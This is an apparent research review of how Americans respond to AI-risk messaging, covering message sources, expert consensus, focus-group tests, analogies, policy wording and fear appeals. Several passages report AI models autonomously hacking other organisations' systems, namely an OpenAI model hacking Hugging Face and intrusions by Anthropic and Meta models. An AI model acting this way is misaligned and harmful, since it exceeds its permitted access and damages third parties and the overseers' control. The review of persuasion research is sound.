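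Most people can't judge for themselves whether an AI system could escape human control, so they may defer to experts. They also discount people who stand to gain from being believed, such as a roofer who says the roof needs replacing, so a warning can be more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest. People have more reason to believe a tobacco executive who says cigarettes kill than a nicotine gum seller who says the same.

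How much a warning should persuade someone depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it even if there were no danger. Suppose a listener puts the chance that AI is dangerous at 10%, and thinks a company leader would warn about it 80% of the time if it were. If the listener thinks the leader would give the same warning only 20% of the time if AI were safe, the warning should raise the 10% to

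0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31, or 31%.

A more cynical listener might suspect that company leaders exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, and would do so 60% of the time even if AI were safe. For this listener, the same calculation gives only 13%. Two people can therefore reasonably respond very differently to the same warning from the same speaker.

### Scientists and journalists

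Brodeur and colleagues varied both the content of a message and its source. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four read a short text about AI's environmental impact, and the control group read nothing. According to the positive text, AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with other measures. According to the negative text, adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each text had two nearly identical versions, one citing a scientist or scientific study and the other a news article.

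Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group averaged 8.5. The table shows how far each version moved that average.

| Text | Citing a scientist | Citing the news |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a lot of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the texts moved opinion by 20 to 30 points, while changing the source moved it by about two points at most. The negative texts covered only electricity and carbon emissions, but they also lowered people's expectations of AI's overall effect on humanity by 10.5 points.

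The results for policy are less clear. The negative texts raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points overall and by 7.6 when they cited a scientist, which implies a rise of about 3.3 for the news version. That difference of about 4.3 points has a margin of error of about 6, estimated from the published p-values, so the scientist may have been no more persuasive than the news article. The positive texts lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.069).

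The source made a significant difference to only one of more than a dozen outcomes, people's preference for AI-enabled fridges. With that many comparisons, chance alone would often produce one such result. Brodeur and his co-authors also cite an earlier study by Hafner, Elmes and Read on household heating choices. In that study, the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness made no difference, but the message's framing mattered a lot.

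This is good evidence against spending much effort on small changes in attribution. It is weaker evidence about famous or controversial speakers. Brodeur and his co-authors didn't name the scientist, readers could easily overlook a phrase such as "according to a recent news article", and the news articles were also about research. Neither source had an obvious stake. Readers who ignore the difference between a scientist and a journalist might still care a lot whether a warning comes from Elon Musk.

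The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, showed voters anonymous quotations about AI from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks; the Republican senator Josh Hawley; and Pope Leo XIV. Voters agreed most with the Pope's statement, followed by Hawley's. Because nobody saw the names, the results don't show whether people agree more with a statement when they know a famous person said it. The think tank could have tested this by showing a second group the same quotations with the speakers' names.

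### Does it help to say that experts agree?

Few experiments have tested messages about expert agreement on the dangers of AI, but many have tested similar messages about climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 10,527 people. Reading that scientists agree that human-caused climate change is real substantially reduced misperceptions, by 0.47 standard deviations, so the average reader ended up with a more accurate view than about 68% of the control group. But it increased belief in climate change only slightly.

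The two results differ because learning what scientists think is easier than changing one's own mind. A reader can accept that almost all climate scientists agree and still think they are wrong, or may already have believed in climate change. A campaigner testing a consensus message would probably find a large effect by asking "Do experts think AI is dangerous?" and a much smaller one by asking "Do you think AI is dangerous?"

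*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments with consensus messages that promoted beneficial AI rather than warning about risks. The experiments drew on the "gateway belief model", in which people first revise their view of how many scientists agree, then their own beliefs, and finally their support for action. The messages increased perceived agreement, which was associated with more favourable beliefs, more hope and more support for AI research. Random assignment directly supports only the effect on perceived agreement. The later steps are less certain because people who believe that scientists agree may differ in other ways from people who don't. The experiments make it plausible that people respond to expert agreement about AI, but they might respond differently to a warning.

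A bigger problem for campaigners is that experts disagree about AI risk. A climate message can truthfully cite near-unanimity, but prominent AI researchers hold "dramatically different views" of the danger, as Field puts it. Many eminent people signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, but the signatories are not a representative sample of their profession. An honest message could cite the median researcher's estimate of about a 5% chance of an outcome such as human extinction. That is alarming for a technology that companies are racing to build, but it also means that most researchers don't expect such an outcome.

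Expert estimates may also lower people's concern. This may have happened in the AI Impacts survey, where the experts' figures were below the typical participant's own. If people move towards the experts' number, a message that gives 5% should raise the estimates of those who start at 1% and lower those of people who start at 20%. Researchers could check this by grouping participants by their initial estimate.

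A lower estimate may not matter much if people never believed their first answer. One reader of the survey's results suspected that people had overstated their estimates, because the world would look different if the typical person really expected an 11% chance of extinction. Someone who says 11% without much thought, and then 5% after hearing from experts, may now take the danger more seriously. The average estimate would not show this change, but asking how much attention the government should pay to the risk might.

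In a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that opinion on AI was not polarised overall, but supporters of different parties differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. An expert warning could therefore divide an audience that would otherwise respond similarly.

### Company leaders

The leaders of AI companies have expertise and a large financial stake, and their warnings seem at first to go against their own interest. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei have all mentioned in interviews a probability of AI catastrophe, or "p(doom)", of about 10–25%, while continuing to develop AI. Some listeners could find such a figure credible because few executives would admit this about their own product. Others could see it as advertising,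 or conclude that nobody who believed it would keep developing AI.

Some people notice on their own the contradiction between warning about AI and building it. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), the polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 American adults in March and April 2026. It quoted two of Musk's warnings, including one that AI is much more dangerous than nuclear warheads, and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risks. The warnings resonated with many respondents, but most didn't trust Musk to manage the danger, and several asked why he was building something he considered so dangerous. A 75-year-old woman quoted in *FOCUS POLL* (2026), Slingshot's summary of the same survey, thought many AI companies were trying to do good but that "profit is their bottom line".

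Polls of trust in company leaders are a poor guide to whether their warnings persuade, because people can believe a warning without trusting the person who gives it to manage the danger. Someone might believe Musk's warning because he is close to the technology, and for the same reason not want him in charge of it. In a CNBC poll of Americans aged 18 to 34, which TechSpot reported, only 31% trusted Altman to act responsibly on AI and 30% trusted Musk. At least 65% distrusted each of the nine technology leaders in the poll. Some of these respondents may still have found Altman's warnings convincing because they saw them as an admission.

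### The Engagious dial tests

Consultants at Engagious tested company leaders' warnings in focus groups on 28 and 29 July 2026. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women heard a script arguing that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

Before the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three men in the script with a real incident. According to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026), a model OpenAI was testing had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on its own. Engagious reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like guesswork or scaremongering in the first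 round now seemed plausible.

Engagious recommends presenting the case for regulation in this order:

1. Current problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems, with the Hugging Face incident as the example.
3. Future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, or AI threatens humanity by itself.
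4. Specific policies, such as government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, and a "kill switch" for turning a system off in a crisis.

The list begins with worries the audience already has, so that the speaker can use their credibility on those to introduce less familiar ones. The incident connects the two because it has already happened but resembles the less familiar dangers. The list ends with specific policies partly because conservatives, who distrusted bureaucracy, accepted them more readily than "more regulation" in general.

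The order is untested. Engagious believed before the research that a message should start with present concerns, and it doesn't report trying any other order. A script that opened with the Hugging Face incident might have worked just as well, or better with people who stop listening after a minute.

### Was it the incident that persuaded people?

Engagious had not expected to need a real example, which makes its finding somewhat more credible than one that confirmed its plans. But the two rounds were not an experiment and had no control group. Engagious also doesn't say how many people took part. If each of the four groups had ten people, each round had 40, and the margin of error on a difference between rounds would be about 22 percentage points, or about 31 for conservatives alone. Engagious gives no figures for the change, so readers can't tell whether it was larger than these margins.

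The biggest problem is that Engagious removed the company leaders and added the incident at the same time. The incident may have persuaded conservatives, or Musk, Altman and Amodei may have put them off, in which case a script with neither the three men nor the incident might have worked just as well.

However, distrust of AI companies doesn't easily explain why conservatives resisted the leaders' warnings. In a corporate reputation poll that Axios (2026) published in May, Republicans were significantly more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies, and OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans. An admission against the speaker's own interest may work best on people who already suspect the speaker of hiding something. A liberal who distrusts OpenAI may hear Altman's warning as a confession, while a conservative who thinks well of the company may assume it is handling the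 problem. This explanation is speculative, and the conservatives in a few focus groups may not resemble Republicans in general.

The script changed in other ways too. The first-round script claimed that AI is making people dumber, which participants doubted because they didn't feel any dumber themselves. Engagious replaced this with a claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. The second script also acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, which may have pre-empted that objection from sceptics. Listeners who found the rest of the script more believable might have taken the section on catastrophe more seriously, whatever example it contained.

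News coverage probably doesn't explain the difference. The story had been public since the week before the first round (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*), and most participants in the second round still hadn't heard of it.

Engagious doesn't name a client, but its summary reads like advice to a campaign for AI regulation. Engagious calls one script "pro-safety" and the other, which promised great benefits from AI, the "opposition script". Participants didn't believe many of the promises about health, food and the economy. Someone who wanted the pro-safety script to win would have had little reason to strengthen the other one. Engagious also didn't report testing a reply to the incident, such as a statement that OpenAI has fixed the fault.

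A proper test would need four versions of the same script: one with only the company leaders, one with only the incident, one with both and one with neither. Researchers could then estimate the effect of the incident by comparing everyone who heard about it with everyone who didn't, and do the same for the leaders. About 2,200 people per version, or 8,800 in total, would be enough to detect a 3-point effect of either. Researchers could also test whether the two work better together, for example because a warning from Altman is more believable once people know what his company's model did.

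Even if the incident made catastrophe seem more plausible, it may not have increased support for regulation. In the first round, participants supported all six policies Engagious proposed whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. A campaigner who only wants support for those policies could perhaps leave out the company leaders and the incident. The incident would matter more if it made supporters care enough to act, but Engagious doesn't report measuring that.

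### How the public responds to real incidents

Real examples don't always make people more worried about AI. When Slingshot Strategies asked about AI in war generally, most of the comments opposed it. The firm then told the same people that the American military had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, and more of them supported this than opposed it. Slingshot attributes the difference to moving from an abstract question to a specific case. But the general question mentioned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the specific one stressed how quickly the military had worked. Whether an example raises or lowers concern probably depends mostly on what happened and how the speaker describes it.

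People may also blame an incident on one company instead of on AI. Slingshot's respondents reacted more strongly to the sexualised images of women and children that Musk's chatbot Grok had produced than to anything else in the survey, and people across the usual dividing lines were angry. But many blamed Musk personally. Someone who thinks the problem is Musk may want him punished and see no need for rules that cover every AI company. Similarly, someone who hears about the Hugging Face incident could conclude that OpenAI was careless without becoming more worried about AI in general.

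Opponents can also use the same incident for their own purposes. According to Perrigo, many people saw the hack as a sign of worse to come once freely downloadable models caught up with OpenAI's. Within days, however, dozens of companies led by the chipmaker Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for defending against attacks, and many of them had urged the American government not to ban open models. People who follow the news may therefore hear several interpretations of an incident, rather than the single one given to a focus group.

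National polls show no clear jump in concern after the incident. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was progressing too quickly (Çelebi, 2026, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*). In early October, 71% of registered voters gave YouGov a similar answer (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). The polls could have missed a small rise because they surveyed different groups and the October figure has a margin of error of 3.4 points.

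The question may also be a poor measure of the incident's effect. Someone who already thought AI was moving too fast because they feared for their job would give the same answer after also becoming worried about rogue AI. The Existential Risk Observatory did find more people naming AI as a possible cause of human extinction in 2026 than in December 2025. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans in September worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but a single poll can't show how many of them had this worry before the summer.

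A rise in concern would also be hard to credit to real incidents alone. Hendrix points out that models from Anthropic and Meta had also intruded on other organisations' systems in the months before the October poll, and that Amodei and other industry leaders had responded by calling for slower development. Most people who followed the story in autumn 2026 would therefore have heard about the incidents and the leaders' warnings at about the same time.

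## Do analogies and choice of words change how people see the risk?

Campaigners can compare AI to a nuclear weapon or an untested medicine, and can call the same law "regulation" or "safety standards". Little of the confident advice they get on these choices is based on tests of messages about AI. In two experiments, changing the words but not the substance made almost no difference. Researchers have seldom tested an analogy separately from the argument around it, so it is unclear which analogy works best, or whether any of them helps.

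An analogy could persuade by giving people a familiar way to think about what causes a harm, who is to blame and how to prevent it. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the public's own metaphors for AI, notes that people use metaphors to make abstract ideas tangible, and cites psychological research in which metaphors for subjects such as crime and illness changed behaviour. Someone who hears that AI is like a new drug can infer, without understanding how AI works, that the manufacturer is at fault if it harms people and that trials before sale would have prevented the harm. The comparison can also mislead, because people may carry over features of drugs that don't fit AI.

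| Analogy | Remedy it suggests | Where it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Treaties, inspections and control of materials | Software is easy to copy, and companies sell AI for everyday use |
| Arms race | A truce, or a faster programme to win | An unsafe system could harm the country that built it |
| Product safety | Testing before sale, recalls and liability | A recall assumes that someone can still withdraw the product |
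| New species | Not creating it, or keeping it contained | AI did not evolve, and may lack the drives of an animal |
| Science fiction | Switching the machine off in time | Film machines often hate people, but a dangerous AI system need not |

### Nuclear weapons

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement put extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, and many warnings have made the same comparison. The nearest thing to a test of its effect is a side experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. One passage suggested that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

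After reading, participants viewed AI's impact on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about humans losing control of AI, the danger the nuclear comparison usually illustrates. Hou and colleagues compared answers before and after the reading, not with a control group. They also asked different questions about safety testing the second time, which may explain some of the fall in confidence. The result for AI's overall impact is more reliable because it came from a single question.

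Even that result is weak evidence about the analogy's effect, because the analogy was a small part of a long and alarming text. To isolate its effect, researchers would need to give two groups the same articles but remove the nuclear comparison from one group's copies.

### The arms race

Zhang and Dafoe tested arms-race messages on 2,000 Americans in a preregistered survey published by GovAI (2019), a research centre on AI governance. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. The control group read nothing more, while the other three groups each read a different short article. One article quoted a national security official and urged America to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that the race could lead to catastrophe, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking, who also spoke of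 using AI for the good of the world.

Respondents then said whether America should invest more in military AI, even if that made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. The table shows the share who agreed with each.

| Article | People | Invest more | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 510 | 49.4% | 48.5% |
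| Stay ahead of China | 505 | 47.8% | 45.9% |
| Dangers of the race, with Musk | 493 | 46.1% | 50.3% |
| Dangers of the race, with Hawking | 492 | 49.7% | 51.2% |

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter from the same survey, concludes that the messages had little effect, except that the Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. This appears to be the relative fall in the average answer, not a fall of 27 percentage points. If "strongly agree" counts as 2 and "strongly disagree" as −2, the average fell from about 0.61 to 0.45. The share who agreed fell by about 3 points, while the share who disagreed rose by 6, from 13.8% to 19.8%.

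Even this modest effect may be due to chance. The researchers tested how three articles affected answers to two questions, and only this one of the six effects was statistically significant. Even if none of the articles had any effect, the chance of at least one significant result would be about one in four. The Hawking article gave much the same warning but didn't change support for military investment, and the article about staying ahead of China didn't raise it either.

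The experiment also can't show the effect of the arms-race analogy, because the control group read about the race too. It tested whether people who had just read about the race would respond to arguments for winning it or escaping it. A group that read about American and Chinese investment in AI without the words "arms race" would have shown whether the analogy made a difference.

More recent polls show how people weigh the race against caution, but they don't test the analogy. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) found that 72% of 2,000 Americans surveyed that year rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. But when Change Research asked 2,299 registered voters to choose in March 2025, a majority preferred stricter rules even if those rules made American companies less competitive. *AI guardrails more popular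 than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar result from a poll for a coalition of artists.

These findings are compatible, since a person can want America to lead and still care more about safety. Similarly, respondents in Zhang and Dafoe's survey didn't treat military investment and cooperation with China as opposites, as support for the two was almost uncorrelated (−0.05). A poll that asks only about leadership will therefore make the public look keener on a race than one that also mentions the drawbacks.

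Critics of the arms race analogy worry more about its effect on governments than on the public. An article from CNAS (2019), an American defence think tank, argues that countries which believe they are in a race will rush to deploy unsafe systems. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the idea of a race also undermines international coordination. AI companies have promoted the idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which the chief executive of Scale AI told President Trump that America "must win the AI war". A campaigner who warns of an arms race to argue for a treaty may therefore remind officials of the case for speed. That is a sensible reason for caution, but a survey of the public can't confirm that officials react this way.

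### Product safety, new species and science fiction

Comparing AI with medicines, aircraft or food appeals to campaigners because people already accept that companies should test these products before selling them. The evidence usually cited for the comparison shows support for safety testing, not whether the comparison increases that support. Safe to Say, a service that tests messages on simulated audiences, claims that 84% agree on safety testing for AI, citing a February 2026 poll of 3,969 likely voters. With support that high, the analogy has little room to increase it. The analogy might still help people remember the proposal or answer an objection. To find out, researchers would have to describe the same testing law to everyone and mention medicines to only half of them.

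Grace and Young tested the comparison with a new species slightly more directly, as one of ten short arguments. It did moderately well, but their samples were small and nobody read the same argument without the comparison to humans and other animals, so we can learn almost nothing from the result about whether the analogy helps.

Campaigners rarely choose science fiction as an analogy, but listeners bring it up themselves, as participants in the Engagious dial tests did when they named films. A film could make a warning easier to imagine, or easier to dismiss as fantasy. In the experiment with single sentences about AI, pictures of menacing film robots had no effect by themselves compared with no picture, though pictures could matter in combination with a sentence. This suggests that a picture of a frightening robot at the top of an article does little alone. It doesn't show what happens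 when a reader already thinks the whole argument comes from a film. The second Engagious script included an admission that the risks sound like science fiction, but it differed from the first in too many other ways to show whether the admission helps.

### FrameWorks Institute's echo and amplifier

The most detailed advice on metaphors for AI comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit organisation that studies how to communicate social issues. In May 2026 it published *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which advises advocates to:

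- define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and add that it isn't aware or conscious like humans
- explain that people shape AI at every stage, from choosing the data to using the results
- describe AI as "echoing" the biases of society, and especially of those with power
- describe AI as "amplifying" those biases
- present AI as a matter of justice, with real examples from areas such as policing and health care

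The Institute repeated the echo and amplifier wording in *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit from August.

This advice is for people who want the public to understand bias, and it may be bad advice for those who want the public to worry about catastrophe. In interviews and focus groups, participants who had said that AI might take over seemed reassured when they heard that it wasn't conscious. The FrameWorks Institute counts this as a benefit because it leaves more room to discuss bias. But AI can be dangerous whether or not it is conscious, as when an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face.

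FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes the tests behind the advice, which involved 8,255 people. The researchers first used interviews to test a wider set of metaphors, comparing AI to steroids, a telescope, a credit score, a rigged game and a carpenter's saw as well as an amplifier. They later ran three survey experiments on 7,867 American adults. Each person in a treatment group read one short message for at least 30 seconds, while the control group read nothing. They then combined the answers into scores from 0 to 100.

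| Message | Belief measured | Difference from control | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75 | No |
| Echo, with a passage on power | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50 | Yes |
| Amplifier | AI is unbiased | −3.99 | Yes |
| Amplifier | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57 | Marginally (p below 0.10) |

The charts call these differences "percent change", so in points on the 100-point scale they may be somewhat smaller.

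The echo metaphor had no clear effect by itself. The version that worked added a claim that powerful people have a lot of control in society and that AI echoes their interests. That claim might have worked just as well without the word "echo". The amplifier metaphor did better, but its messages also explained how bias gets into AI, which could account for the whole effect. Two other messages used neither metaphor and explained that AI is only as good as its data. One of them had an effect of 7.24 on one measure, larger than any in the table.

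FrameWorks Institute may already have the data to separate the effect of the metaphor from that of the explanation. One message in the third experiment described AI as a product of human choices in a biased society, much as the echo message did, but in plain words. The published analysis compares each message only with the control group. Comparing these two groups with each other would give a rough estimate of what "echo" adds, though the plain message was also longer and ended by calling for new policies.

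The number of tests is another reason for caution. Across the three experiments, the researchers tried 32 messages and asked at least five sets of questions, which makes at least 160 comparisons. If none of the messages had an effect, about eight comparisons would still pass the usual 5% threshold, about four in the intended direction. The charts that support the recommendations mark five results as significant. Some of these effects are probably real, because explaining that AI learns from biased data ought to help people understand that AI can be biased. But the results are too weak to show that "echo" or "amplify" is the best word to use.

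The researchers also asked about support for specific laws, but they published only the effects on understanding, so the results don't show that either metaphor builds support for regulation. The survey experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so most respondents had little or no experience of chatbots. The same messages might affect people who now use AI every day differently.

### When only the words change

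The main experiment by Hou and colleagues is a much cleaner test of language. Critics often object to saying that AI "thinks" or "decides", because these words may lead people to overestimate it or fear it for the wrong reasons. The researchers edited explanatory articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions with the same content. Depending on the version, people read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The analysis covered 718 people who each read seven or eight pages and passed a comprehension test.

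The humanlike language made little difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of control, safety testing and AI's impact on society, and was inconclusive on the other. The study could have missed a small effect, and years of such language might have a larger effect than one sitting. Still, the result gives campaigners little reason to expect much from replacing "the AI decided" with "the system produced", or the reverse.

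GovAI found much the same with a shorter test. It asked respondents whether society should carefully manage "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", choosing the term at random. Agreement was about equally strong for all three, though "robots" might seem more likely to remind people of films. Brodeur and colleagues also found that content mattered far more than a small change in attribution.

None of these experiments tested the name of a policy. "Regulation" and "ban" have political associations that "mechanism" doesn't, so they could matter more.

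### Can one word cost 20 points?

Safe to Say claims that a single word can lower support by 9 to 20 points. It attributes the figures to research by the Potential Energy Coalition, a climate communications group, on more than 60,000 people in 23 countries. It advises campaigners to say "standards" instead of "regulation", a word it says makes conservatives think of control and lost freedom.

The 9 to 20 points probably come from the Potential Energy Coalition's climate report, *Later is Too Late*. The report used an online survey of adults in 23 countries between June and August 2023, with help from Yale University's climate communication programme, according to Hadwen's (2023) *Review of "Later is Too Late" report produced by Potential Energy Coalition*. Hadwen reviews each chapter but mentions no comparison of policy words, so the figure remains unconfirmed.

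Even if the figures are right, they come from a survey about climate policy. They don't show that "standards" beats "regulation" by a similar margin for AI, and they can't show anything about "superintelligence". Safe to Say also warns that people turn "accountability" into "more regulations" when they repeat a message, but that finding comes from simulated conversations between language models.

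Two surveys give some reason to doubt that the word "regulation" is so damaging for AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries on whether "AI requires regulation". Support was substantial everywhere, and political ideology did not predict it. In the United States, Change Research found that Republicans were more opposed to AI regulation than other voters, but more Republicans wanted it than opposed it. Neither survey tested another word, so "standards" might still have drawn more support.

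### A different word or a different policy?

Comparisons of policy words often have a more basic fault: the policy changes along with the word. Banning petrol cars and setting emission standards for them are different laws, so if the ban gets 15 points less support, people may just prefer the milder law. In a review of the psychology of framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) ask whether framing effects threaten people's autonomy or are a rational response to differences in what the words convey. With words such as "ban", the second explanation is often better.

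The same problem arises with AI:

| Comparison | What changes besides the word |
|---|---|
| The same testing law, called "regulation" or "safety standards" | Nothing |
| "Ban superintelligence" or "set safety standards for superintelligence" | Whether companies may build it at all |
| "Ban" or "pause" | How long the prohibition lasts |
| "Superintelligence" or "AI" | Which systems the law covers |

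Only the first row tests wording, and only if respondents read what the law does. Without that description, one person may imagine "AI regulation" as a ban on chatbots and another as a yearly inspection, while both would take "safety standards" to mean the inspection. Conservatives in the Engagious focus groups preferred specific policies to "more regulation", but they also learned from those policies what the government would do, so wording alone may not explain their preference.

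*Governing Artificial Intelligence* used a conjoint experiment to test which policies people prefer. In this design, respondents judge proposals whose features are combined at random, which shows how much each feature raises or lowers support. It can't show whether a proposal would be more popular under another name.

To test fairly whether the words "pause" or "superintelligence" change support for a policy, researchers would have to spell out the policy. All participants could read that a law would forbid companies to train AI systems far more capable than humans until independent scientists judged it safe. Half would see the law called a "pause" and half a "ban", or half would see the word "superintelligence" and half would not, so any difference in support would be due to the label.

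If word choice reduces support as much as Safe to Say claims, a small experiment could detect it. With support near 50%, about 480 people per group would be enough to detect a 9-point difference with 80% power, and about 100 per group would be enough for a 20-point difference. Until someone runs this experiment for a given law, the safest course is to describe the law accurately, because a campaigner who wants a ban but asks for "standards" may gain support for a different policy.

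## Do frightening messages lead to dismissal or fatalism?

Some campaigners worry that people who hear about human extinction will stop listening or give up. Research on frightening health messages suggests that fear usually persuades people, especially when the message also offers a remedy. Researchers have rarely measured whether warnings about AI make people feel hopeless.

People can fail to respond to a warning in at least four ways, and a campaigner would need to answer each one differently.

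| Reaction | What the person thinks | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | AI can't cause a catastrophe | Better evidence or a clearer explanation |
| Other priorities | AI may be dangerous, but climate change is more urgent | Reasons to prepare early, or a request that takes little effort |
| Fatalism | AI will probably end badly, and nobody can stop it | A remedy that looks achievable |
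| Backfire | This warning is so overblown that AI must be safer than I thought | A different message, or none |

Polls often don't separate these reactions. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race and 45% were not. People could say they are "not concerned" because they think this is impossible, have more pressing worries or have accepted it as inevitable. A poll also can't show whether a message backfired, because it has no control group.

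### Why did some people reject the extinction statement?

In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement on extinction risk from AI, and 59% agreed with it while 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a follow-up survey in which Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers. About 31% (342 people) disagreed, and the researchers sorted their comments by theme, with some comments fitting more than one.

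| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% | Climate change is a closer danger |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments using AI against their own people are a bigger threat |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | AI only does what people program it to do |
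| AI has benefits | 8.8% | People should embrace the technology |
| AI isn't capable of harm | 5.0% | A computer without emotions has no reason to take over |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Worried people watch too many films |

Few people explicitly rejected the idea of extinction. The 23.4% who did were about 80 people, or 7% of the full sample. Some of them still wanted careful monitoring of AI or feared what people would do with it.

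The statement's wording probably made "other priorities" more common, because it put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to that comparison. They may still have wanted governments to reduce the risk from AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that comparisons with other threats may provoke a backlash, but the comments can't confirm this, since people can reject a comparison without becoming less worried about AI. Researchers could test this by removing pandemics and nuclear war from the statement for half of respondents.

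Younger people were more likely than older people to cite other priorities (43% versus 28%), often climate change. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers had not planned the comparison and recommend repeating it.

Many of those who answered "not yet" seemed to think that nobody needed to worry about AI until it could cause extinction, but governments may need years to prepare. These answers are the most likely to have changed since 2023, because AI systems can now do far more, and people who have heard about the Hugging Face incident may be less sure that the danger is remote.

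No later survey seems to have asked the public for its reasons in the same way. The closest is Field's 2025 survey of AI experts, which asked whether "we can always just turn off" AI systems that behave badly. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that are too capable for people to check unaided), 15% agreed, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. The 41% is far more than the 8.8% of objectors in the 2023 survey who mentioned human control, but Field's participants only had to agree with a sentence, while the objectors had to think of the point themselves. The belief that people can always turn AI off may therefore be much more common among the public than the comments suggest.

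Rethink Priorities warns that some of the reasons people give may be rationalisations, and that people might keep objecting even after someone has answered their stated objection. The focus groups in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) showed that disbelief does not always lead people to oppose regulation.

### Three proposed psychological barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for the public's weak response to extinction warnings. They propose three barriers:

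- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** People who are reminded of death defend their self-esteem and existing beliefs, so they play down or reject the message.
- **Underestimating exponential growth.** People don't grasp how fast repeated doubling adds up, so forecasts of rapid AI progress seem unrealistic.
- **Lacking a personal reference point.** People engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

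All three explanations are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from studies of other subjects. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that the first or third affects responses to AI warnings, and they cite none for the second. Extinction ranked last in their own message test, but the test could not identify the reason.

Some of their other results fit poorly with the first barrier. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better than messages about extinction. The researchers also report that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news coverage of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. If reminders of death generally made people turn away, those stories should have done so too. Perhaps people avoid thinking about their own death and not other people's, but that narrower theory would need its own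 test.

The second barrier concerns a well-documented error, which is to treat exponential growth as linear. If an AI system's abilities doubled every month, they would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, but someone who expected the first month's gain to repeat each month would predict a 13-fold rise. People can understand this arithmetic and still doubt that the doubling will continue, as several experts in Field's survey did. A lesson on exponential growth would therefore help only people who had made the error.

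The third barrier relies on the "self-reference effect", the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. But people can remember a message without acting on it, and participants in Social Change Lab's trial were more willing to act on harms to others. Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss an apparent counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that moved public opinion. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. That may be right, but if news images and other people's memories count as personal reference points, a campaigner could perhaps supply one for AI, for instance with a real incident.

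### Do reminders of death make people defensive?

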